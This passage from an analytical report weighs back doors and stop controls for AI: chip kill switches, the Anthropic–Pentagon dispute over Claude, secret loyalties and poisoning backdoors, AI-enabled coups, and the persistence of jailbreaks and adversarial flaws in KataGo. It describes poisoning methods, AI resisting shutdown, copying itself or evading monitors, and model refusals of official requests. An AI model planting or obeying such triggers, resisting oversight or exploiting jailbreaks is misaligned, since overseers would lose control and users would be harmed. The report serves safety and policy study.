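
The dispute over back doors has now reached the chips that run most advanced AI. Some policymakers want controls that would make smuggled chips useless in China, including ways to disable them remotely. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, rejected the idea in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), writing that there is "no such thing as a 'good' secret backdoor" and calling built-in kill switches a gift to hackers.

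Nvidia's best argument is that its chips run medical scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars as well as AI models. A thief who could disable all of them at once might kill people, so *L* in the earlier inequality would be very large.

That is a strong argument against one switch that controls every chip, but a switch could cover a smaller group. As an invented example, suppose that 100 data centres have stop controls and each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen.

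| | One key for all 100 | A separate key for each |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of centres that thieves could stop | 5 | 5 |
| Chance that they could stop at least one | 5% | 99.4% |
| Chance that they could stop all 100 | 5% | Practically zero |

Separate keys make a small incident almost certain but a shutdown of all 100 centres at once extremely unlikely. If hospitals and other services can move their work to another data centre, separate keys are much safer. But they also make it slower to stop an AI that has spread to all 100 centres, so limiting *L* may lower *e*. Their safety advantage shrinks if the owners keep all 100 keys in one place.

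Nvidia also cites Clipper, but its claim that flaws in the chip could have let malicious parties "tamper with the software" is misleading. Blaze found a way for users to escape government wiretaps, and NIST quoted his statement that the method didn't let attackers read encrypted traffic. Clipper is better evidence for Nvidia's point that such a system attracts distrust than for its point about hackers.

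Nvidia has a commercial interest in this dispute. Foreign customers may hesitate to buy chips that Washington could turn off, and stricter controls could reduce sales. Nvidia still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). That interest is a reason to check Nvidia's technical claims but not to dismiss them, since many of the specialists who opposed back doors in 2015 had no stake in chip sales.

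Nvidia distinguishes a hardware kill switch from optional software that the user controls. It later moved away from optional software, announcing on 30 November 2026 that customers outside the United States who rent out AI computing power would have to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track chips for US government audits.

### The Chip Security Act

The main proposal in Congress, the Chip Security Act, would track chips rather than switch them off. Introduced in May 2025, it would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to the bill tracker in WTFVote's *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal reports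 that Scott's approval was the last one needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act will probably become law, but as of 5 December it had not.

One method would use the travel time of a signal. A trusted server sends a message to a chip and measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, and the message has to go both ways. If the answer takes *t* milliseconds, the chip is at most

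200 × *t* / 2 = 100*t* kilometres

away. An answer in 0.8 milliseconds would put the chip within 80 kilometres, or about 50 miles. A chip smuggled from Singapore to Shenzhen, some 2,600 kilometres away, would need at least 26 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore. The smuggler can make the answer slower but can't make it faster than the fibre allows.

The chip has to sign its answer with a secret key so that an accomplice near the server can't reply in its place. If a smuggler extracted that key, the accomplice could sign the reply too. The location check depends on authentication, as an off switch does, but an attacker who defeats the check can only fake a chip's location.

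The Chip Security Act would not require kill switches, but it would not ban them either. Supporters at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund write in *The Chip Security Act* that the Act "explicitly forbids these mechanisms". The clause they quote only bars anyone from construing the Act as *requiring* a mechanism that hinders a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch". A company could still add one voluntarily, and a later law could require it.

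Their claim that a location check is much less dangerous than Clipper is stronger. The software would measure a chip's position within about 50 miles, without reading its data or interrupting its work. Companies would hold the results and notify the government if they had credible evidence of smuggling or tampering. The Action Fund says developers could add the check through a software update. Anyone who can send such an update might also be able to send one that disables the chip, but the existing update system already creates that risk, and the location check adds little to it.

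The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the Act, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that tracking was feasible. Nvidia did not respond to a request to confirm this, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster's account is second-hand, but the Action Fund also points to working prototypes on Nvidia's H100 chips.

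Other critics think the Act is too weak. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that the version approved in March allows "periodic" inspections as one way to comply. The Commerce Department would have up to a year after the Act became law to choose and require one of the permitted methods. A smuggler who knows when inspectors are coming can move the evidence beforehand. Random inspections would be harder to evade and would not need new access to the chips.

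None of this would let an overseer halt a dangerous AI. Location checks could help a government find the chips an AI is using, but somebody would still have to cut the power or get the owner to do it. A true kill switch in the chip could be more effective, because retraining the model would not remove it. But it would also be the control with the largest *L* if thieves got the key.

### A product that fights back

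The security cases are an imperfect guide to AI because encryption products and phone exchanges don't resist their owners. With Ericsson's exchanges, the only opponents were people, and engineers could switch off the tapping feature. An AI system might disguise its behaviour or copy itself to another computer, so its overseers could need an emergency control that the owner of a phone exchange would not.

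*H*, the harm that the back door itself would prevent, could also be much larger for AI than it was for Clipper. When police couldn't use a back door in a phone, they could search a computer, question a witness or plant a microphone, and those alternatives lowered *H*. Overseers have alternatives with AI too, such as cutting off its electricity, but a capable AI that acted to keep itself running might work against several of them at once.

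The AI's resistance can also make a back door less reliable. The closest comparison is the Clipper user, who had the chip in hand and a reason to defeat its controls. Blaze found a way around them with a sample card and tens of thousands of automated tries. An AI with access to its own stop mechanism could run the same kind of search and keep the results secret.

Overseers may therefore have a better reason to want emergency access to an AI than police had to want access to telephones, but they can't assume that the access will work. The stop control has to resist both outside attackers and the AI it is meant to stop, which is a harder requirement than any of the four back doors had to meet.

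## When the danger is the person who holds the controls

Authentication can keep impostors away from an AI system's off switch, but it can't stop an authorized overseer from misusing their access. A chief executive or a president may be entitled to give an AI system orders and still use it to spy on opponents or to stay in power. An overseer who does that is an attacker in the sense used here, because they are exceeding their authority. Their orders still pass authentication. In the earlier inequality, *q* is the chance that an attacker uses the weakness, so it has to include the chance that an overseer becomes an attacker.

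People may also disagree about who the overseer is. In 2026, the US government and Anthropic each objected to the other's control over Claude, and two federal courts examined how much control Anthropic had.

### The Pentagon's fear of its supplier

According to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon, which the government now calls the Department of War, used Claude Gov, a version for national security work. Anthropic's terms prohibited, among other things, mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI could pick a target and launch a strike by itself. In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its other restrictions but not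 those two.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, told the Pentagon to designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier's technology out of sensitive systems. He accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

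In a four-page memo giving the Pentagon's reasons, under secretary Emil Michael wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He later said that at a December 2025 meeting Anthropic had told the Pentagon to call the company in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. He also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identified the operation as the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Before the designation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use.

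In this report's terms, the Pentagon feared that Claude had an exploitable weakness and that Anthropic was the key holder. Anthropic denied this, telling an appeals court in April that it had no access to Claude once the military had deployed it, and no kill switch (Miller and Swift, *No 'kill switch' to block US military's use of Claude*, 2026).

### No access after deployment

The Pentagon had based its designation on two different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge it in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. Lin found it undisputed that

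- Anthropic could not "access, alter, or shut down" a model after the Pentagon had deployed it
- Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude
- a deployed model didn't change by itself, and Anthropic could change it only by training a new model to replace it
- the Pentagon decided when to deploy a new model, and it and its cloud providers tested each one first.

The two restrictions were contract terms that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing. Claude Gov included a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score, but the monitor couldn't intervene and Anthropic couldn't see the scores.

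Much of this came from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public-sector business, so the evidence was one-sided. But the government had the opportunity to contradict it and didn't, and relied on the same declaration to describe how the Pentagon tests models. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and its case against Anthropic in particular rested on a lack of trust.

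The government's lawyers then raised a different danger, that Anthropic could "preemptively and surreptitiously alter the behavior of the model in advance", before the Pentagon received it. The district court answered that the government had given no reason to expect sabotage from a company that stated its conditions openly, and no evidence that the Pentagon's tests would miss such changes.

The first answer is stronger than the second. The Pentagon tests a model by giving it prompts that imitate real work and comparing its answers with those of other models and of people. This should reveal a new version that refuses to plan a supply route. It probably wouldn't reveal a carefully hidden trigger, since some backdoors are undetectable by any practical test. So the finding that Anthropic had no access to deployed models doesn't prove that it couldn't have put a stop trigger in the weights.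 Nobody produced evidence that it had, though, and Lin pointed out that many defence suppliers could slip unwanted functions into an update.

Lin also doubted that the government feared sabotage. Days before the designation, Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude without restrictions. The day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the contract, "I think we are very close here". Lin concluded that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it in public.

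### Power over the next version

On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, considered the other law and reached the opposite result by two votes to one. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, upheld the Pentagon's decision to exclude Claude.

The law in the California case concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system. But the law before the D.C. Circuit, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to, among other things, "deny" its function. According to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully controlling something and "deny" to mean declining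 to allow it. Neither meaning required a bad motive, so the majority considered "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it".

The majority could then use Anthropic's own descriptions of its safety work as evidence. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse certain tasks, such as making biological weapons, and to follow a written constitution of principles and values. Katsas wrote that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Lin had found one such case much less troubling. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had been using the ordinary commercial Claude, which refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem.

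The majority's reply to Anthropic's statement about kill switches matters most for the larger dispute. Bot Mutiny reports that the court said Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Anthropic could therefore decide what the next version of Claude would refuse to do, even though it couldn't stop Claude in the middle of a battle. The Pentagon could keep running a version it had tested and trusted, but that version would soon be out of date.

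This is real leverage, and it would remain even if every back door were removed from the deployed model. But it works slowly, so the Pentagon can test the new version, reject it and look for another supplier while the old version keeps working. It couldn't do that if somebody pressed a kill switch during an operation. Every supplier has the same leverage, because if the Pentagon replaces Claude with a competitor's model, that competitor will train the next version. To escape it entirely, the Pentagon would have to train its own models or get the right and the means to retrain a supplier's.

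The two rulings conflict less than their outcomes suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, according to Bot Mutiny. But the courts do disagree about why the government acted. Lin found that it was largely because of what Anthropic had said in public, whereas the D.C. Circuit found that it was because Anthropic had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

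### The dissent

Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the 2018 law was about deception. In her view, the words around "manipulate", including "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", limit its meaning to "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means", so a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" would not count. She warned that the company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the label.

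This distinction is useful outside the courtroom because a buyer can plan around a restriction, buy something else or argue about the terms only if they know the restriction exists. The majority's reading covers both disclosed and hidden restrictions. That may make sense for an army that only cares whether its software will work, but it gives suppliers less reason to disclose what they train their models to refuse. CCIA, a trade association that supported Anthropic in court, objects that the ruling treats open licensing terms as a security threat. Its members sell technology to the government, so they have a stake in the outcome.

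On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. The court had not decided by 20 November. That day, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling stands unless the full court agrees to rehear the case.

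### Secret loyalties

Anthropic published its restrictions and argued about them in court. A developer could instead secretly train a model to serve a particular person or government, or a spy could arrange this without the developer's knowledge. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, call this a secret loyalty and define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The "or" means that the definition also rules out a change that a chief executive authorises but hides from the model's users.

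Banerjee and Aarne distinguish sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion, which makes it work for the attacker. They describe three increasingly sophisticated kinds of subversion.

| Attack | What the model does | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | Performs worse than it should | Unlikely at present; performance tests should reveal it |
| Ideological bias | Favours one political side | Possible; fairly easy to detect |
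| Basic backdoor | Misbehaves when it reads a trigger | Demonstrated |
| Secret loyalty | Schemes for a hidden principal, with no trigger | Conjecture |

The evidence for backdoors is good. In 2025, a researcher known as Pliny the Liberator placed malicious text in public code repositories. DeepSeek trained its R1 model on the text, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. Banerjee and Aarne also cite an experiment in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The larger models didn't need more malicious documents than the smaller ones, even though they trained on much more text.

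This makes poisoned data hard to find by spot checks. Suppose 250 of 100 million training documents are malicious and an auditor reads 10,000 at random. The chance of reading even one malicious document is

1 − (1 − 250/100,000,000)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 2.5%

Software can check every document, but an attacker who learns how the filter works can write text that passes it.

Banerjee and Aarne open with an invented story set in 2028. Chinese spies study an American company's filters and fill public code repositories with text that gets past them. The company's coding agent then adds subtle security flaws to software, but only when it sees signs that the software is American, and nobody notices for nine months. This agent has a backdoor with a broad trigger rather than a secret loyalty, so the story is fairly close to what researchers have already demonstrated.

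A model with a secret loyalty would not need a trigger. It would understand its own situation, look for ways to help its hidden principal and wait when somebody might be watching. Banerjee and Aarne think present models lack the awareness, intelligence and agency for this but may soon have them. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had some of the relevant abilities, but they had no secret loyalty. Nobody has shown that an attacker can give a model a loyalty to one person that survives testing and further training.

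If somebody trained a model to be secretly loyal without needing a trigger, the methods for finding triggers would be of little use. An auditor could instead set a honeypot, such as a chance to help the company's chief executive hide a fraud. But the auditor would have to guess whom the model served, and a model loyal to a foreign intelligence service might pass this test by reporting the chief executive at once.

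Banerjee and Aarne propose four kinds of defence, all of which they consider underdeveloped:

- securing the computers on which developers train and run models, with access controls, tamper-proof logs and checks on insiders
- filtering training data and recording where it came from
- examining finished models, both by testing their behaviour and by looking for suspicious patterns in the weights
- monitoring models in use and blocking harmful actions, on the assumption that some compromised models will pass every earlier check.

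The last one doesn't require anyone to discover the loyalty. A monitor that blocks an unauthorised bank transfer works whether the model made a mistake or was stealing for somebody. But whoever controls the monitor can switch it off, and a monitor built on the same model may have the same loyalty.

### Obedience and seizures of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* that an openly obedient model might help somebody seize power on request, even if it had no secret loyalty. Seizing power has usually required many people to cooperate, including soldiers, police and officials, and some coups fail because they refuse. If AI systems took over enough of their work and obeyed whoever was in charge, a leader could do without their cooperation. Davidson and colleagues also warn about secret loyalties, and about a small group having sole access to the most capable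 systems.

A hypothetical coup shows how much refusal can matter. Suppose the coup needs ten military units, and each commander would independently cooperate 70% of the time. The chance that all ten cooperate is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%. If a perfectly obedient AI ran all ten units, the chance would be 100%. Training the AI to refuse illegal orders 90% of the time would help, but ten copies of one model may respond alike, so the coup could still succeed about one time in ten. Ten human commanders who each independently refused 90% of the time would almost never all cooperate. Using models from several developers would make their failures less likely to coincide.

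The Anthropic case involved a milder version of the same argument. Amodei had written publicly that firm limits were needed to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism", and told the Pentagon that existing law didn't anticipate what AI could do with data about Americans. On that view, permission for "all lawful uses" is a weak safeguard, because surveillance can become much more powerful without becoming illegal. Hegseth replied that such decisions belong to the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives". This objection is serious because voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs Anthropic. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, though he claimed the right to refuse to supply a product for two uses.

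An AI that judged for itself whether its overseers were legitimate would be a check on both the company and the government. But it would also be harder to correct. Suppose that one order in 10,000 is part of an illegitimate seizure of power, and that the AI recognises 99% of such orders but also wrongly suspects 1% of ordinary ones. The share of its suspicions that are correct is

(0.0001 × 0.99) / (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 1%

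About 99 of every 100 of the AI's suspicions would be about honest overseers. These numbers are invented, but real seizures of power are rare, so even an AI with good judgment would raise mostly false alarms. An AI that fought its overseers whenever it became suspicious would usually be fighting honest ones.

Making an AI judge whether its overseer is legitimate also gives it a new weakness, which anyone who can write a convincing lie can try to exploit. Someone who wanted Claude to ignore its developer could send it forged news reports that criminals had taken over Anthropic. Such a forgery would be more useful against an AI that was better at resisting corrupt overseers.

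### How Claude's constitution handles the conflict

The January 2026 version of *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic trains Claude to follow, addresses this conflict. It asks Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Its reasoning resembles that of Davidson and colleagues. Since seizing power has traditionally needed many people's cooperation, Claude should think of itself as one of the people who might refuse. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

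But Anthropic also asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human oversight. Claude may object to an instruction and decline to carry it out. It shouldn't lie to its overseers, sabotage their work, copy itself to another computer, or resist retraining or shutdown.

Anthropic applies much the same rule when the people overseeing Claude are the wrongdoers. If Claude has strong evidence that thieves have stolen its weights, or that Anthropic's official processes are engaged in extreme misconduct, it should stop helping and become passive. Even then, it generally shouldn't deceive anyone or resist being shut down. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude might therefore not resist even when resisting would be right.

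The rule makes a false alarm much less dangerous. If Claude wrongly suspects an honest overseer, the overseer loses some work but can still inspect the model, retrain it or turn it off. An attacker who forges evidence of a coup at Anthropic can cause a denial of service by making Claude stop working, but shouldn't be able to make Claude fight its real overseers.

The drawback is that a corrupt overseer can also retrain the model. If Claude refuses to help a company's leaders plan a coup but doesn't resist when they train the refusal away, it has only delayed them. Training takes time and involves other people, who may object or talk to a journalist, so the delay could still be valuable, but only if someone outside the model acts in that time.

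A written rule also doesn't guarantee that the trained model follows it. Anthropic wrote that the constitution covers its general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an outsider can't assume that a version made for a particular customer has the same limits. The constitution is also an example of what worried the D.C. Circuit, a supplier putting a set of values into its product, although anyone can read the constitution, unlike a secret loyalty.

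### Sharing the keys

Requiring two of three keys protects well against thieves, but it may do nothing to stop a corrupt chief executive, who can choose the other key holders.

Suppose a chief executive wants to retrain a model to be secretly loyal to them. In this invented example, each key holder they appointed has an 80% chance of agreeing, each outsider has a 10% chance, and everyone decides independently.

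| Who must approve | Chance that the order goes through |
|---|---|
| One appointee | 80% |
| Any two of three appointees | 90% |
| All three appointees | 51% |
| Any two of one appointee and two outsiders | 15% |

Requiring keys from two of the chief executive's three appointees is a worse safeguard than requiring a key from a single appointee, because the chief executive can still proceed if one of the three refuses. Bringing in outsiders makes much more difference than adding keys.

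Outsiders may also block orders they should approve, which was the Pentagon's complaint about Anthropic. If a control needs one key from the Pentagon and one from the supplier, each has a veto. Adding a third key, perhaps held by a judge, would let any two holders proceed without the other. In the example, suppose the appointee approves every proper order and each outsider wrongly refuses one in ten. Then 81% of proper orders go through if all three must agree, and 99% if any two are enough.

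The appeals court's reasoning also suggests that orders to change an AI's training data, written principles or weights most need approval from more than one person. If a company splits control of the off switch but lets one executive decide how to train the next version, it has left the more powerful control unprotected.

### Logs and audits

Records can deter abuse or at least expose it later. Vodafone destroyed logs after the Greek phone taps, so a useful log has to resist the organisation that keeps it. One method gives each entry a short fingerprint that depends on the entry before it:

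*h*ₙ = *H*(entry *n*, *h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *H* is a public formula that makes it impractical to find two inputs with the same fingerprint. If somebody changes entry 50, its fingerprint and every later one change. A company could still recalculate the whole chain after changing an entry, so it has to regularly send the latest fingerprint to an outsider, who can check that the old records still produce it.

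This protects what people record, but it doesn't ensure that they record everything. If an executive asks an engineer in a corridor to add some documents to the training data, the log may show only an ordinary update. Poisoning by outsiders is even harder to detect, because the log will show that the company collected public code, but not that some of it was malicious.

An auditor therefore has to examine the model and its training as well as the log. The auditor's independence matters as much as their skill, because a company planning to abuse its model would use a veto like the one Anthropic held over METR's review of its risk report.

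A government auditor has a similar problem. Banerjee and Aarne want US intelligence agencies to test AI companies' security, a standards agency to write voluntary guidance, and the Department of Homeland Security to run a centre for sharing information about threats. These are sensible defences against Chinese spies, but they would be much less reliable against a president who wanted the military's AI to be personally loyal, because those agencies report to the president. An auditor who answered to a legislature or a court would be a better check in that case, and several auditors who answered to different institutions would be better than one.

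### The power to stop and nothing else

An overseer can also hold a key that only stops the system. Somebody with that key can't remove the AI's safeguards, teach it a new loyalty or make it spy on anyone. This suits an outside body that needs to act in an emergency but that nobody wants running the company.

In war, people may fear the power to stop an AI system more than any other power over it. Michael's memo was mainly about Claude failing when soldiers needed it, and an enemy who obtained the stop key for a missile defence system wouldn't need any other key. For such systems, *L*, the harm an attacker can do, could be as large with a stop key as with a key that steers.

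A supplier may not need that key to refuse to take part. It can decline to provide the next version and leave the current one running while the buyer finds a replacement. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, and Hegseth's order allowed up to six months for the change. A contract could set that period in advance, so a supplier could withdraw from work it considered wrong without cutting off an army mid-operation. But during those months the buyer could keep using the old version for the purpose that made the supplier withdraw.

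## Do weaknesses last as AI systems grow more capable?

An overseer who knows of a weakness today may not need to use it for years. By then the AI will probably be several versions newer and much more capable. If the weakness is gone, *e* in the earlier inequality (the chance that the weakness works when needed) is zero. Some of the best evidence on whether weaknesses last comes from the board game Go, which programs have played far better than people for years.

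### How a poor player beat KataGo

KataGo learned Go mainly by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests promising moves, and KataGo then tries out how the game might continue. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo.

The attacking program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of each game. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run the network on any position but couldn't read the weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full KataGo, so the researchers started with early, weaker versions, then moved on to later ones and gave KataGo more time to look ahead.

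The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo didn't look ahead. The researchers added a rule against passing too soon, and the attacker lost its next 1,000 games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired KataGo.

This attacker found a more serious flaw. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones, then captured the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 steps of look-ahead per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. With 10 million steps, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of games. Training the attacker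 took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo.

The attacker plays Go badly, and human amateurs can beat it. But a Go expert on the team studied its games, learned its strategy, and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot online more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Professionals and enthusiasts had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none had exploited the flaw.

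### Three failed defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began fixing the weakness by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that looked ahead only 32 steps. Wang and colleagues then gave the attacker about 50% more training. It used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against the same version looking ahead 4,096 steps.

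Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this repair and two more ambitious ones in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* In one, an attacker and a defender took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers used a transformer in place of KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods and so might lose track of a long ring. The resulting program played at the level of top humans.

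| Defence | Look-ahead per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's repair, December 2023 | 4,096 steps | 65% |
| Developer's repair, May 2024 | 65,536 steps | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 steps | 42% |
| Transformer network | 65,536 steps | 78% |

All the attackers in the table used some form of the ring. Another attacker used an unrelated trick that made KataGo give away two stones without gaining anything in return, and it beat the December 2023 version 91% of the time at 512 steps.

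The defences made KataGo harder to beat. After the nine rounds, the researchers trained a fresh attacker that had never played the earlier defenders. It won 81% of games at 512 steps, with less than 5% of the defender's computing, but only 4% at 4,096 steps. Stopping known attacks also took less computing than developing them. Over the nine rounds, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender to resist them. KataGo could learn to avoid each ring it had encountered, but it didn't learn the general idea, which people can easily teach a novice.

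Tseng and colleagues tested KataGo only up to its May 2024 version, so it may have improved since. But image classifiers have had a similar history. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini says researchers wrote more than 9,000 papers in ten years about tricking image classifiers, and that the best defences had improved little in the last four.

### A flaw that remains and a flaw that overseers can use

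People who want to keep a weakness can point out that KataGo became far better than any human without losing its flaw. Opponents can respond that a program found the flaw through a search that queried KataGo's network but had no access to its weights. An AI that could retrain itself could run the same search on a copy of itself, and could use the weights too.

However, finding a flaw is easier than getting rid of every flaw like it. If a rebellious AI has the same trouble as KataGo, it may remove the weakness its overseers know about and still have many others. The overseers would then need to find a new one during the emergency. Retraining the attacker against the repaired KataGo took the equivalent of about 1,155 days on a single graphics chip. A thousand such chips would need about 28 hours, even if they shared the work perfectly.

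Overseers would also need a version of the AI to practise attacking. KataGo did not change while the attacker trained against it, but an escaped AI may keep changing, and its overseers may have only an old copy. That copy could be a poor guide, since an attack that Wang and colleagues developed against an early version of KataGo worked badly against later ones.

Criminals have an easier task than overseers. They can search for months, attack any of several AI systems and wait until something works, whereas overseers need a weakness in one particular AI at one particular time. A supply of undiscovered flaws therefore probably raises *q*, the chance that an attacker uses a weakness, more than it raises *e*.

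In March 2023, Gleave's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gave a 20% chance that people would solve adversarial robustness before AI became powerful enough to transform society, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that nobody could practically exploit the systems to cause a catastrophe. These figures imply an 80% chance that the first transformative systems would still be exploitable, though perhaps only for the short useful period that Gleave predicted. The figures were personal estimates, and much of the evidence on language models is newer.

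### Jailbreaks take longer to find

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compares two leading models released six months apart. The experts got past the first model's safeguards in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public. The second model took them more than seven hours, roughly 40 times as long, and required a new attack. But they had found a universal jailbreak in every system tested, and the jailbroken models answered about as accurately as similar models with no safeguards.

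The seven-hour figure comes from biological misuse, one of the best-defended areas. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by the leader of the AISI team, reports that recent models from different developers took from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. One model took about five hours to break on requests for help with biological misuse, but only about 10 minutes on other harmful requests. Models with downloadable weights, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro, are much easier to break.

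The time experts need has not clearly kept rising since then. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that Davies's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from the newest version of ChatGPT. Hacking and biology have different defences, so this doesn't mean progress has stopped. In a test of GPT-5.5 around the same time, the team's jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

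The next model, GPT-5.6, had similar weaknesses. AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of testing before the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card (the safety document published with the model). OpenAI fixed the jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expected further work to uncover more like them.

In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it tested the released model with low-effort attacks, while AISI's experts tested versions that OpenAI was still repairing. AISI has also had unusual access to OpenAI's systems. In earlier work on biological misuse, OpenAI gave AISI unreleased safeguards, models with some guardrails removed and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off some defences so AISI could test the others separately.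 As with KataGo, the searchers had help that most attackers would lack, so an outsider would probably need much longer to find a universal jailbreak.

How long experts need to find a jailbreak also depends on their tools. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Davies says attackers have improved whenever defenders have, and he expects that to continue.

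### More capable doesn't mean harder to break

UK AISI found only a weak correlation between models' scores on a difficult science test and their resistance to attacks in a public jailbreaking competition. Differences in capability accounted for less than a tenth of the differences in resistance (R² = 0.097). This suggests that the weakness won't fade simply because models become more intelligent. AISI attributes most of the improvement in resistance to the money and effort that developers put into defences.

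Jailbreaks are therefore likely to last longest in models whose developers spend little on removing them. This is bad for safety, because a careless developer is also less likely to have competent overseers ready to use the weakness.

At a careful company, the type of defence matters because many improvements come from filters around the model, which the company's own overseers can switch off. If they then question the model directly, the seven hours that an outsider needs may be a poor guide to how long they would take. But developers are also hardening the models themselves. OpenAI says it strengthened the surrounding filters for GPT-5.6 and then invested further in the model's own training for GPT-6 Astra, which came out in September 2026. On OpenAI's tests of hacking jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Overseers can't undo training as easily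 as they can switch off a filter, though they can go back to an older copy or retrain the model.

All these tests measure whether a person can get forbidden help from a model, not whether an overseer could get a true confession from a model that was hiding something. A model might refuse to explain how to hack a bank but readily admit to cheating on a test, or the reverse.

### When the model recognises the test

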